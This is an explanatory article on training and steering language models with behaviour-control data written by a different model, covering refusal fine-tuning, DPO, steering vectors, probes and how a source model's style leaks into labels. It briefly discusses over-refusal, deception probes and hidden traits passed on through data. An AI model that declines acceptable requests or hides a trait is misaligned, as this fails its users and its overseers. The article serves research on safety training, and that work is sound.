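# When the data used to control a model's behaviour was written by a different model

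## How one model's text is used to control another

A large language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, but much of its behaviour comes from a later and far smaller set of examples, such as requests with the refusals a developer wants, pairs of better and worse answers, and statements that illustrate honesty or deceit. People used to write most of these examples. Now a language model often writes them, and it is frequently a different model from the one they are used to control.

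A team that wants its small open model to turn down dangerous requests can send a few thousand such requests to a larger commercial model, keep the refusals that come back, and train the small model to reproduce them. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same method as a baseline in *SafeChain*. They trained two open reasoning models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 40,000 prompts, some of them harmless, paired with safe answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both models became much safer but lost some of their skill at mathematics and code. It is less clear what else they learned from GPT-3.5.

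The small model here is the target model, whose behaviour someone wants to train, steer or monitor. GPT-3.5 is the source model, a different model that wrote or labelled the data. The examples are behaviour-control data, meaning any data used to make a model refuse, prefer, avoid, show or reveal some behaviour.

### The jobs of a source model

Several models can contribute to one dataset, because the work can be split between them. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis*, distinguish between the instructions, responses, labels and pairwise judgements that an annotating model can supply. For behaviour control, somebody also has to describe the trait first. The remaining steps are writing the prompts, writing the responses, and labelling or filtering the result.

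*SafeChain* uses one model to write the responses in its main dataset and another to filter them. Jiang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection whose adversarial prompts came from language models imitating the tactics of real users. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning, wrote five responses to each prompt. Llama-Guard then checked the responses. It is a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe, unsafe or refused. The researchers kept a prompt only if all five responses passed, and then kept one of the five at random. The finished set holds 11,056 of the original 12,500 plain harmless prompts but only 8,591 of the 12,500 plain harmful ones. Because one failed response was enough to remove a prompt, the target model gets no training on the harmful requests that the source model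 had trouble answering safely.

People most easily overlook the job of describing the trait. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues built a large collection of scored answers of the same name. They wrote one guiding principle by hand for each of four qualities, including honesty, and had GPT-4 write ten more. They put these principles in the answering models' instructions to draw out different behaviour. GPT-4 thus helped describe honesty, and it also answered some of the prompts and scored every answer. This arrangement invites preference leakage, in which a judge model favours models that learned from its own data or a related model's. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also points to UltraFeedback pairs in which both answers have the same score, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

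The division of labour matters most when a dataset is labelled "self-generated". *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) had target models write their own refusals. It placed an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, sampled the model's reply, and trained the model on the replies that passed a filter. But the prompts came from *SafeChain*, already sorted into harmful and harmless, and the filter was a version of Llama-Guard. Only the writer of the responses had changed. A model trained entirely on its own responses can therefore still learn someone else's view of which requests to refuse.

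### What developers do with the examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest use of another model's text. For a prompt $x$ and an approved response $y$, training lowers $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the response. This makes every token of the response more likely. If the response is a refusal, the target model is trained to reproduce its apology, length and list of helplines in the same way as the decision to refuse.

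Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to replace a longer procedure, in which developers first fit a reward model to people's choices and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward without letting it drift far from where it began. The best possible model under that procedure has a known form, and from it one can read the reward back off:

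$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the target before training. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the procedure penalises drift. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that is very expensive to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, however, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

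$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the dispreferred one is $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. $\Delta$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The loss multiplies the difference between the two answers' values of $\Delta$ by $\beta$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. At the start of training the difference is 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the other a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect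 on its weights. The reference model implicitly constrains how far the trained model drifts (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

This formula doesn't represent why one answer is better. Learning any regular difference between the two answers will lower the loss, whether that difference is candour or the use of bullet points. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) therefore divides the differences within a pair into desired and noisy ones, a distinction that is useful well beyond DPO.

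Steering leaves the weights alone. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One of them asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and offers a yes and a no. The model reads the question twice, once with the letter of the wanted answer at the end and once with the other letter. The researchers record the activations at that letter, subtract, and average over the dataset:

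$$v_L=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,c_p,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[a_L(p,c_p)-a_L(p,c_n)\right]$$

Here $a_L$ stands for the activations at layer $L$, $p$ for the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ for the positive and negative answers. While the model writes, the developer adds a multiple of $v_L$ at each new token, or subtracts it to get less of the behaviour.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that this average is the single shift that moves the negative examples onto the positive ones with the least squared error. The proof holds for any set of examples, so it doesn't show that the shift captures only the intended concept. Averaging removes differences that vary randomly from pair to pair, but if all the positive examples share a tone that the negative ones lack, the average will include that tone as well as the concept. This is partly why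 Panickssery and colleagues kept each pair identical except for its last letter.

The text used for activation steering may come from another source, but the activations always come from the model being steered. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) used one refusal dataset on Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and each model needed its own steering vectors.

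A probe reads a model's activations, whereas a steering vector changes them. The probe is a small classifier, in the simplest case $\sigma(w^\top h+b)$, where $h$ is an activation and the developer fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples. Its output estimates the probability that a property, such as dishonesty, is present. The weights of such a classifier can also serve as a steering vector, as they do in one of the methods that Im and Li compare.

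### Whose words, and in which half of the pair

On-policy data consists of responses that the target model itself generated. Off-policy data comes from any other source, such as another model, a person or a template. The same file can be off-policy for one model and on-policy for another. For example, the *SafeChain* responses are off-policy for a 7-billion-parameter student but on-policy for the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote them. In the strictest usage, "on-policy" covers only samples from the model as it stands at each step of training. Lee and colleagues sample once from a frozen copy of the starting model, which takes much less computation, and the result still counts as the target's own text.

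In the original DPO recipe, by Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both answers to every prompt. They expected developers to prefer reusing public datasets. If developers could not obtain the model that wrote the data, they advised first training the reference model on the preferred answers, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

Pairs of positive and negative examples can be same-source, where one model wrote both, or mixed-source, where different models wrote them. In a mixed-source pair, authorship wholly or partly reveals the label. Whether a pair is same-source is independent of whether it is on-policy. Huang and Goyal trained Llama models on pairs written entirely by Google's Gemma 2, which makes the pairs same-source and off-policy. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes pairs that can be half on-policy, because the preferred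 answer comes from the top scorers in a pool of models while the rejected one always comes from a TeleChat model. This rule seems sensible because it shows the target model its own weaker work, but it also means that no other model's style ever appears in the rejected answers.

How well authorship predicts the labels depends on who assigns them. If the developer always labels the stronger model's answer as better, authorship predicts every label. When Huang and Goyal had a reward model choose between answers by Gemma 2 and by a Mistral model, about 70% of the chosen answers were Gemma's. A source-only baseline, which predicts the labels from signs of authorship alone, could therefore reach about 70% accuracy on that dataset.

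| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967, from six public datasets | Four models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | Scores by GPT-4 | Mixed-source once paired |
| orca_dpo_pairs | OpenOrca, a public instruction set | GPT-4 preferred, a Llama 13B model rejected | Fixed by author | Mixed-source pairs |
| SafeChain | WildJailbreak | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-Guard as filter | Single responses |
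| Anthropic's evaluation questions, as adapted for steering Llama 2 | People for most behaviours; GPT-4 for added refusal and hallucination sets | Answer letters | Set with the question | Same-source pairs, one letter apart |

Users of orca_dpo_pairs, a well-known public dataset, evidently disagree about which models wrote it. The table's account comes from *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Preference Packing* (2026), which still trains on the dataset's roughly 12,700 pairs, attributes the responses to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and mentions no Llama model. Panickssery and colleagues took their Anthropic questions from a collection best known for its model-written items, but most came from its human-written part.

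UltraFeedback also includes an early attempt to keep style from becoming a proxy for quality. Cui and colleagues filled the pool with stronger and weaker models from the same families, so that a given writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. The table cannot show whether that was enough, since the pool included both GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model.

### Why teams borrow

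The first reason to use another model's text is cost. Cui and colleagues describe human preference data as limited by money, time and the annotators' knowledge, and they collected more than a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback instead. Sampling several answers to each of 60,000 prompts from the target model and scoring them also takes a lot of compute when the model is large. That work must be repeated for every new target, whereas a finished off-policy dataset can be reused for any number of them.

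Another reason to use a different model's text is quality. A stronger model can write a correct answer or a considered refusal where a small one cannot, and a judge can only pick the best of the responses it is given.

The last reason is that some behaviour rarely occurs on its own. When Jiang and colleagues gave QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the 310 harmful requests in the StrongReject test, 97.1% of its answers were safe. The other nine or so were far too few to train a detector on. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model had the opposite problem, giving only about 60 safe answers to the same requests. Examples of deliberate deception are even harder to collect, because someone must also establish that the model had the correct information when it gave a false answer. So developers instruct a model to misbehave, write the examples themselves, or take them from a model that misbehaves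 more readily.

### What might come across

A target model that learns from examples written by another model could pick up three kinds of traits that nobody meant to teach it. One is style, such as length, layout, stock phrases and emojis. Style does the most harm when it correlates with the labels. It is then an annotation artifact, a pattern that comes from how the data was produced and predicts the label even without the intended concept. A probe or a preference-trained model can learn that pattern instead of the concept.

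Another is the concept boundary, the line that a model or dataset draws between cases that fall under a concept and cases that do not. Suppose a source model treats every question about lock-picking as a request for help with burglary. A target that learns from its refusals may do the same, even if its own prose sounds natural. Testers look for errors on both sides of the boundary. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts on which a model gives a harmful answer, and over-refusal, which is declining acceptable requests. A misplaced boundary can lower the attack success rate while increasing over-refusal, or the reverse.

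The last possibility is a hidden trait, such as a preference or disposition that no example mentions. Subliminal learning is when a model picks up a trait from data whose content has nothing to do with that trait. A patient reader of the dataset can see stylistic quirks and misplaced boundaries, but could check every line for a hidden trait and find nothing to remove.

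## What a text reveals about the model that wrote it, and what a trained model picks up

Style is easier to measure than a misplaced concept boundary or a hidden trait. Researchers collect several models' answers to the same prompts and train a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. If all the models wrote alike, the classifier would do no better than chance.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether an answer was written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. Their prompts came from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 for training and the rest for testing. The classifier was a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers, with an extra layer to pick the author.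 It correctly identified the author of 97.1% of the test answers, against 20% by chance.

Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were nearly as easy to tell apart, at 96.3% accuracy against 25% by chance. The classifier for these models still reached 92.4% when the prompts came from a different collection, of real users' conversations. Asking the models to write plain text, with no lists or bold type, only lowered accuracy to 91.4%. Models from the same family were harder to distinguish, and accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen 2.5. When one model wrote all the answers under different sampling settings, such as more or less randomness, the classifier did little better than chance at telling the settings apart. The signature therefore belongs mostly to the model, and changing the temperature doesn't remove it.

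### What is left after cleaning

A developer who borrows text might try to edit out signs of which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of edits, training a new classifier on the edited text each time. A high score therefore means the edited text still contains enough information to identify its author, even if the most obvious clues are gone.

| Edit | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four open models (chance 25%) |
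|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Same, with the words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Only the formatting kept, all words blanked out | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |

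The score for shuffled words measures how much of the signature comes from vocabulary alone. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often began with "according to the text" and used "the" and "of" less than the other models. Find-and-replace could remove many of these patterns.

The classifier lost only about five points when the answers were translated into Chinese, even though almost no English wording survives the translation. It must have relied on things that a translator keeps, such as what an answer says, in what order, and in how much detail. When Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe the differences, it described GPT-4o's answers as long and explanatory and Claude's as short and limited to the essentials. Three other judge models largely agreed. Part of the signature is therefore in the content, so cleaning up the format doesn't remove all of it.

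The 91.8% accuracy may overstate how large that part is, because translators also tend to keep the layout, such as a list with five bullets, and layout alone was enough for 73.1%. The summaries are a stricter test because they put everything into one paragraph. Accuracy was much lower on them, but still nearly three times chance.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated wording from layout in text from eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick and a version of DeepSeek V4. With 799 prompts and a much simpler classifier, they identified the right model 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Full paraphrasing alone lowered this to 71.9%. Cutting off the openings and endings and removing all formatting, capitals and punctuation lowered it to 67.0%. Doing both lowered it to 55.9%, still more than four times chance.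 Their results also confirm the worry about layout, because a classifier that saw only structural features, such as length, headings and punctuation, lost just four points when the text was paraphrased.

The best evidence that content matters comes from image captions. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had several models describe the same 10,000 pictures, and their classifier identified which model wrote a caption more than 99% of the time. When they removed sentence style by reducing the captions of three of the models to keywords, the classifier was still right 92.9% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The models had mentioned different details. Gemini often described the camera angle, for instance, while Claude described the lighting.

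In the same experiment, Tao and colleagues gave the full captions to image generators and trained a second classifier to identify whose caption had produced each picture. Its accuracy reached only about 50%. Most of what distinguished the captions had no visible effect on the pictures. However, the image generators were only following the captions as prompts and had not been trained on them, so the result doesn't show what training would have passed on.

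The signature is also stronger when the task leaves the model more freedom. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on other prompts and then tested it by type of task. It identified the correct model 95.3% of the time when the models gave advice or argued a case, but only 35.9% of the time when they rewrote a given text. Assigning a model a role constrains it much less than asking it to rewrite a text. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), language models wrote political analyses in fixed roles, and Claude could often identify which model had written an analysis without any training for the task. Its score, averaged over the possible models, was 70.4%, compared with 20% by chance, though Llama scored only about 24%.

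Behaviour-control data covers this whole range. The steering pairs for Llama 2 differed only in a single answer letter, which leaves almost no room for an author's habits to show. A refusal that includes an explanation and suggested alternatives is close to advice, the type of text in which authorship was easiest to detect.

### What the target model takes over

A model trained on text with a signature doesn't necessarily acquire that signature. Sun and colleagues tested whether it does in two fine-tuning experiments that mirror each other.

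Different models can come to write almost alike when they are trained on the same text. In one experiment, researchers trained two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. (A base model has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant.) A classifier could identify which of the two had written a text 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% of the time afterwards, where guessing would give 50%.

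In the other experiment, they trained one copy of the base model Qwen 2.5 7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma to the same prompts. A classifier could tell the two copies' answers apart 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the answers of Llama and Gemma themselves. The source of the data was the only planned difference between the copies, so it must account for nearly all of the difference the classifier detected.

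The remaining gap between 59.8% and 50% has at least two possible explanations. Llama and Gemma may have kept some of their own habits, or the randomness of training may be enough to explain the gap. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that other researchers have found telltale differences even between models trained on identical data.

The Qwen experiment shows that the two copies differ from each other because of their data, but it doesn't show that each one resembles its source. Testing that requires comparing a target model's text directly with text from several possible sources. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) made this comparison. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on summaries, reasoning or general answers written by one of five larger models, then tried to identify the source from the target's output.

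The obvious methods of identifying the source model failed. Counting shared words often picked the wrong one. On one set of science questions, the target's text overlapped slightly more with text from Llama 3 70B and Mixtral than with text from its real source, Llama 3 8B. Choosing the candidate that assigned the highest probability to the target's text did not work either. Gemma, for example, assigned a rather low probability to summaries by a model that had learned from Gemma.

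Part-of-speech patterns, which replace each word with its grammatical category, worked better. "Let me try", "Let me recall" and "Let me write" all become verb, pronoun, verb. A model that has picked up this habit from its source can apply it to a new problem with new vocabulary, where a search for copied phrases would find little. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a classifier on the 50 most common four-part patterns in the sources' own text and tested it on the targets' text. It was right in 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% by chance.

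The advantage of grammar over vocabulary was smaller than this contrast may suggest. A classifier trained on sequences of one to four words scored 44% to 68%. Grammatical patterns gave clearly better results on everyday reasoning questions (69% versus 56%), slightly better results on news summaries, and results one point worse on general instructions. Simple overlap is a poor guide to the source, but both wording and grammar carry over to the trained model to some extent.

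GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, but Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same inheritance in nineteen newer target models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Their paper, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, was meant to help outsiders trace a model's teacher. Each target was trained on answers from one of three sources: GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 3 8B. Llama 3.3 often divides a solution into numbered steps, and models trained on its answers wrote headings such as "Step 2: Recall the". Models trained on Qwen wrote "Let me try", and those trained on GPT-OSS wrote clipped notes like its own, such as "Compute product". These patterns appeared on problems from a different collection than the one used in training. When all three sources wrote under identical sampling settings, each target still moved closer to its own source than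 to the other candidates.

Inherited patterns can survive further reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on a different source can quickly overwrite them. Jang and colleagues examined twelve public models that various groups had developed further from two small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new text from R1, and R1's patterns were still detectable in all of them. Jang and colleagues also ran 36 experiments in which they fine-tuned a model a second time, on 800 responses from a different source. After 40 responses, 16 of the 36 models resembled the new source most, and after 200 responses all of them did. By the end of a similar set of runs, attempts to identify the first source did no better than guessing. Some safety datasets contain thousands of responses, which is more than enough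 to change how a model writes if refusals behave like these examples.

A target can resemble its source more than it resembles any other model and still be distinguishable from it. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with the larger models they were trained to imitate. A classifier could tell Gemma 2 2B from Gemma 2 27B 77.9% of the time, and it was almost never wrong for one Mistral pair.

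The target also learns the style of the dataset, which may not be how the source usually writes. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40,000 worked chemistry problems by Kimi K3. Before training, Qwen3-8B interrupted its reasoning to go back and revise about 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 0.23 in Kimi K3's solutions, and 0.27 in Qwen3-8B's after training. But Kimi K3 had been given the recorded answers, and its instructions asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings. Either could explain why it revised so rarely, so Qwen3-8B may have picked up the effects of a prompt it was never given.

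### Style without the ability behind it

Researchers first noticed how readily style transfers while trying to match ChatGPT. In 2023 many developers were training open models on its answers, and some reported that they had nearly caught up. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several models this way in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The results looked excellent at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

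The trained model resembled ChatGPT mostly in style, and the raters had mistaken its confident, well-organised prose for knowledge. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the trained model 81%, and ChatGPT, when sampled again, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% after training. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31.

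Narrow imitation worked better. Training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the factual test raised the same model's score from 17 to 22 and a larger model's from 20 to 27. So imitation can pass on ability, but the 2023 result shows that a broad mix of conversations passes on style far more easily.

Later work has made it harder to separate style from skill. *SafeChain*'s reasoning models lost some mathematical ability when they learned from GPT-3.5, but a better source can have the opposite effect. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with one that had only reinforcement learning. The model trained on R1's reasoning picked up its frequent use of logical connectives and humanlike expressions, and the researchers suspect that this way of reasoning helps make R1 effective. In mathematics, a habit such as stopping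 to check a result is part of both style and skill.

Even then, the benefit depends on the task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), very small models learned to summarise and label articles from one of two 8-billion-parameter models. The small model whose teacher used explicit reasoning wrote much better summaries, scoring 76.2 against 57.0 on checks that ignored tone. The two small models were about equal at assigning labels from a fixed list.

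These findings don't make an inherited style a safety problem, because a refusal in ChatGPT's voice protects people as well as one in the target model's own voice. Almost all of the experiments used general dialogue, summaries or technical problems, so they provide little evidence on whether a model trained on another model's refusals or examples of deceit picks up that model's judgement along with its phrasing.

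Gudibande and colleagues came closest to addressing that question, almost in passing. Their ChatGPT conversations included some in which ChatGPT declined to answer, and the models trained on them became less toxic and began to decline requests in a similar way, though nobody had selected the conversations for that purpose. But the researchers measured the change with an automatic toxicity score, which doesn't distinguish between refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

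## How the author of an example becomes a shortcut for its label

A writer's habits become an annotation artifact when they appear mostly in the positive or mostly in the negative examples. Researchers found this problem in data written by people, before language models wrote much training data. They studied it most closely in natural language inference, which tests whether a system can work out what follows from a sentence.

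### Guessing the label from half the example

The test gives a premise and a hypothesis and asks how they are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so it is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. For SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, crowd workers read image captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. MultiNLI used the same method with more varied texts.

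In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though the label is supposed to depend on the premise too. The classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the same baseline.

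It could do this because the workers had found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail, so "tall", "sad" and "because" were common. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any other activity in a photograph. Length was also informative, as half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

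Each example can still be correct, because the problem is in the distribution and can't be seen by reading examples one at a time. This problem made the leading models of the time look more capable than they were. The best of the three models that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% on the rest.

Deleting the easy examples does not reliably remove the shortcut. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the label is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the artifacts across the labels instead.

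### Learning the annotator

Many workers arrived at these tricks independently, so the give-away words came from the task as much as from any one person. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for signs of individual writers. One of their datasets was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of them. A classifier scored 0.8 out of 1 at recognising that person's questions. When the researchers gave a model each question's writer as input, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%, although who wrote a question should have no bearing on the science.

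Geva and colleagues then tested models on questions by people who had written none of the training data. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 12 to 23 points, compared with a random split of the same size. To check whether those people had simply written harder questions, they took the most productive annotators one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each person's questions into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not have happened if the questions had been hard in themselves.

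MultiNLI showed little of this effect. It has 380 annotators and some 400,000 examples, and the classifier struggled to recognise even the most productive annotators. The models had apparently learned something about both the task and the annotators, and the annotators mattered more where a few people had written most of the data. Behaviour-control data written by one or two language models is an extreme case of this.

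### The same test with models as the authors

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the SNLI instructions to language models instead of people. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. The researchers then trained classifiers on one author's hypotheses and tested them on every author's. In each cell below, the first number is for a classifier that only counts words and the second is for BERT, a small language model from 2018. Chance is about 0.33.

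| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on people (SNLI) | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.96 |

Labels were easier to predict from the models' hypotheses than from the human-written ones in SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Ten well-chosen words were enough to label more than 60% of any model's hypotheses correctly, but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

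Most surprisingly, classifiers trained only on human writing (top row) did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (0.82 and 0.88) than on people's (0.64 and 0.72). GPT-4 must therefore have used many of the same tricks as the crowd workers, and used them more consistently. For example, 84% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, compared with 91% in GPT-4's set. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's hypotheses transferred less well to people's, presumably because human writing has no equivalent of GPT-4's use of swimming pools.

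The shared instructions probably explain part of the overlap. SNLI's guidelines used the example about the dogs, which mentions animals outdoors and a couch. In the longer version of their study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) point out that several of the models' give-away words appear in the prompt. SNLI might also have been in GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same premises, and a manual review of thousands of examples found no sign of paraphrasing.

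An artifact can therefore come from the writing task or from the model that wrote the example, and switching to another model removes only the second kind. If two models write refusals under the same instructions, a classifier trained on one model's examples can do well on the other's without having learned what a refusal is for. The study covers three models and one prompt, so the proportions could be quite different with other models or prompts.

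Models that supply only labels or preferences also leave traces in the data. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of model-made data, from single labels to free text, with human equivalents and reported that the models often missed minority views and complicated preferences.

### A detector that can read the provenance

Safety researchers often build a dataset by pooling several existing ones, and an example's source can then predict its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 18 such datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, such as a collection of Enron office emails. A probe could score well on those eleven by recognising where a prompt came from. Another classifier could identify the source dataset from the model's activations 96.6% of the time, so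 this information was available to the probes.

The usual way to test such a probe is to hold back some examples from every dataset. In that test, Fomin's probe ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held back one entire dataset at a time, the figure fell to 91.2%, which is about 22 times as many mistakes. Provenance doesn't explain the whole gap, because an unfamiliar dataset may also contain unfamiliar attacks. A gap of 12.5 points in accuracy remained on the datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, where provenance alone doesn't determine the label.

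### How much authorship ends up in a steering vector

When a steering vector is a difference of average activations, the effect of mixed authorship can be calculated directly. The calculation is the same whether or not the examples come in matched pairs, although *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that matching reduces confounding from content.

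Suppose two authors wrote the examples, and call one of them the source model. Let $c$ be the direction, with length 1, along which the target model represents the concept. Let $u$ be the direction, also with length 1, along which the source model's text differs from the other author's. A positive example lies a distance $a$ further along $c$ than a negative one, and an example by the source model lies a distance $s$ further along $u$. If the source model wrote a share $p$ of the positive examples and a share $q$ of the negative ones, the two averages are

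$$\mu_+=m+a\,c+p\,s\,u,\qquad \mu_-=m+q\,s\,u$$

where $m$ is the average for negative examples by the other author. Subtracting gives the steering vector:

$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-=a\,c+(p-q)\,s\,u$$

The vector is a concept term of size $a$ plus a source term of size $b=(p-q)s$. If $c$ and $u$ are at right angles, the cosine between the vector and the concept is

$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the vector points exactly along the concept, and 0 means that it has nothing to do with it. Take $a=1$ and $s=3$, so that authorship moves the activations three times as far as the concept does:

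| Source model's share of positives / negatives | Source term $b$ | Cosine with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 3.0 | 0.32 |
| 80% / 20% | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1 |

When one source wrote all the examples with the concept and another wrote all those without it, each step along the vector moves the target model three times as far toward the source's style as toward the concept. Turning up the steering strength increases both movements, and collecting more pairs doesn't help because the source difference is systematic. Partial rebalancing helps a lot. Equal shares, which same-source pairs have automatically, remove the source term altogether. This is the algebraic version of Gururangan and colleagues' advice.

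These values of $a$ and $s$ are only illustrative. If authorship moved the activations half as far as the concept did, even fully mixed sources would give a cosine of 0.89. The number of pairs also limits which values of $p$ and $q$ a developer can choose. Activation Addition, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, uses a single pair, so $p$ and $q$ can only be 0 or 1.

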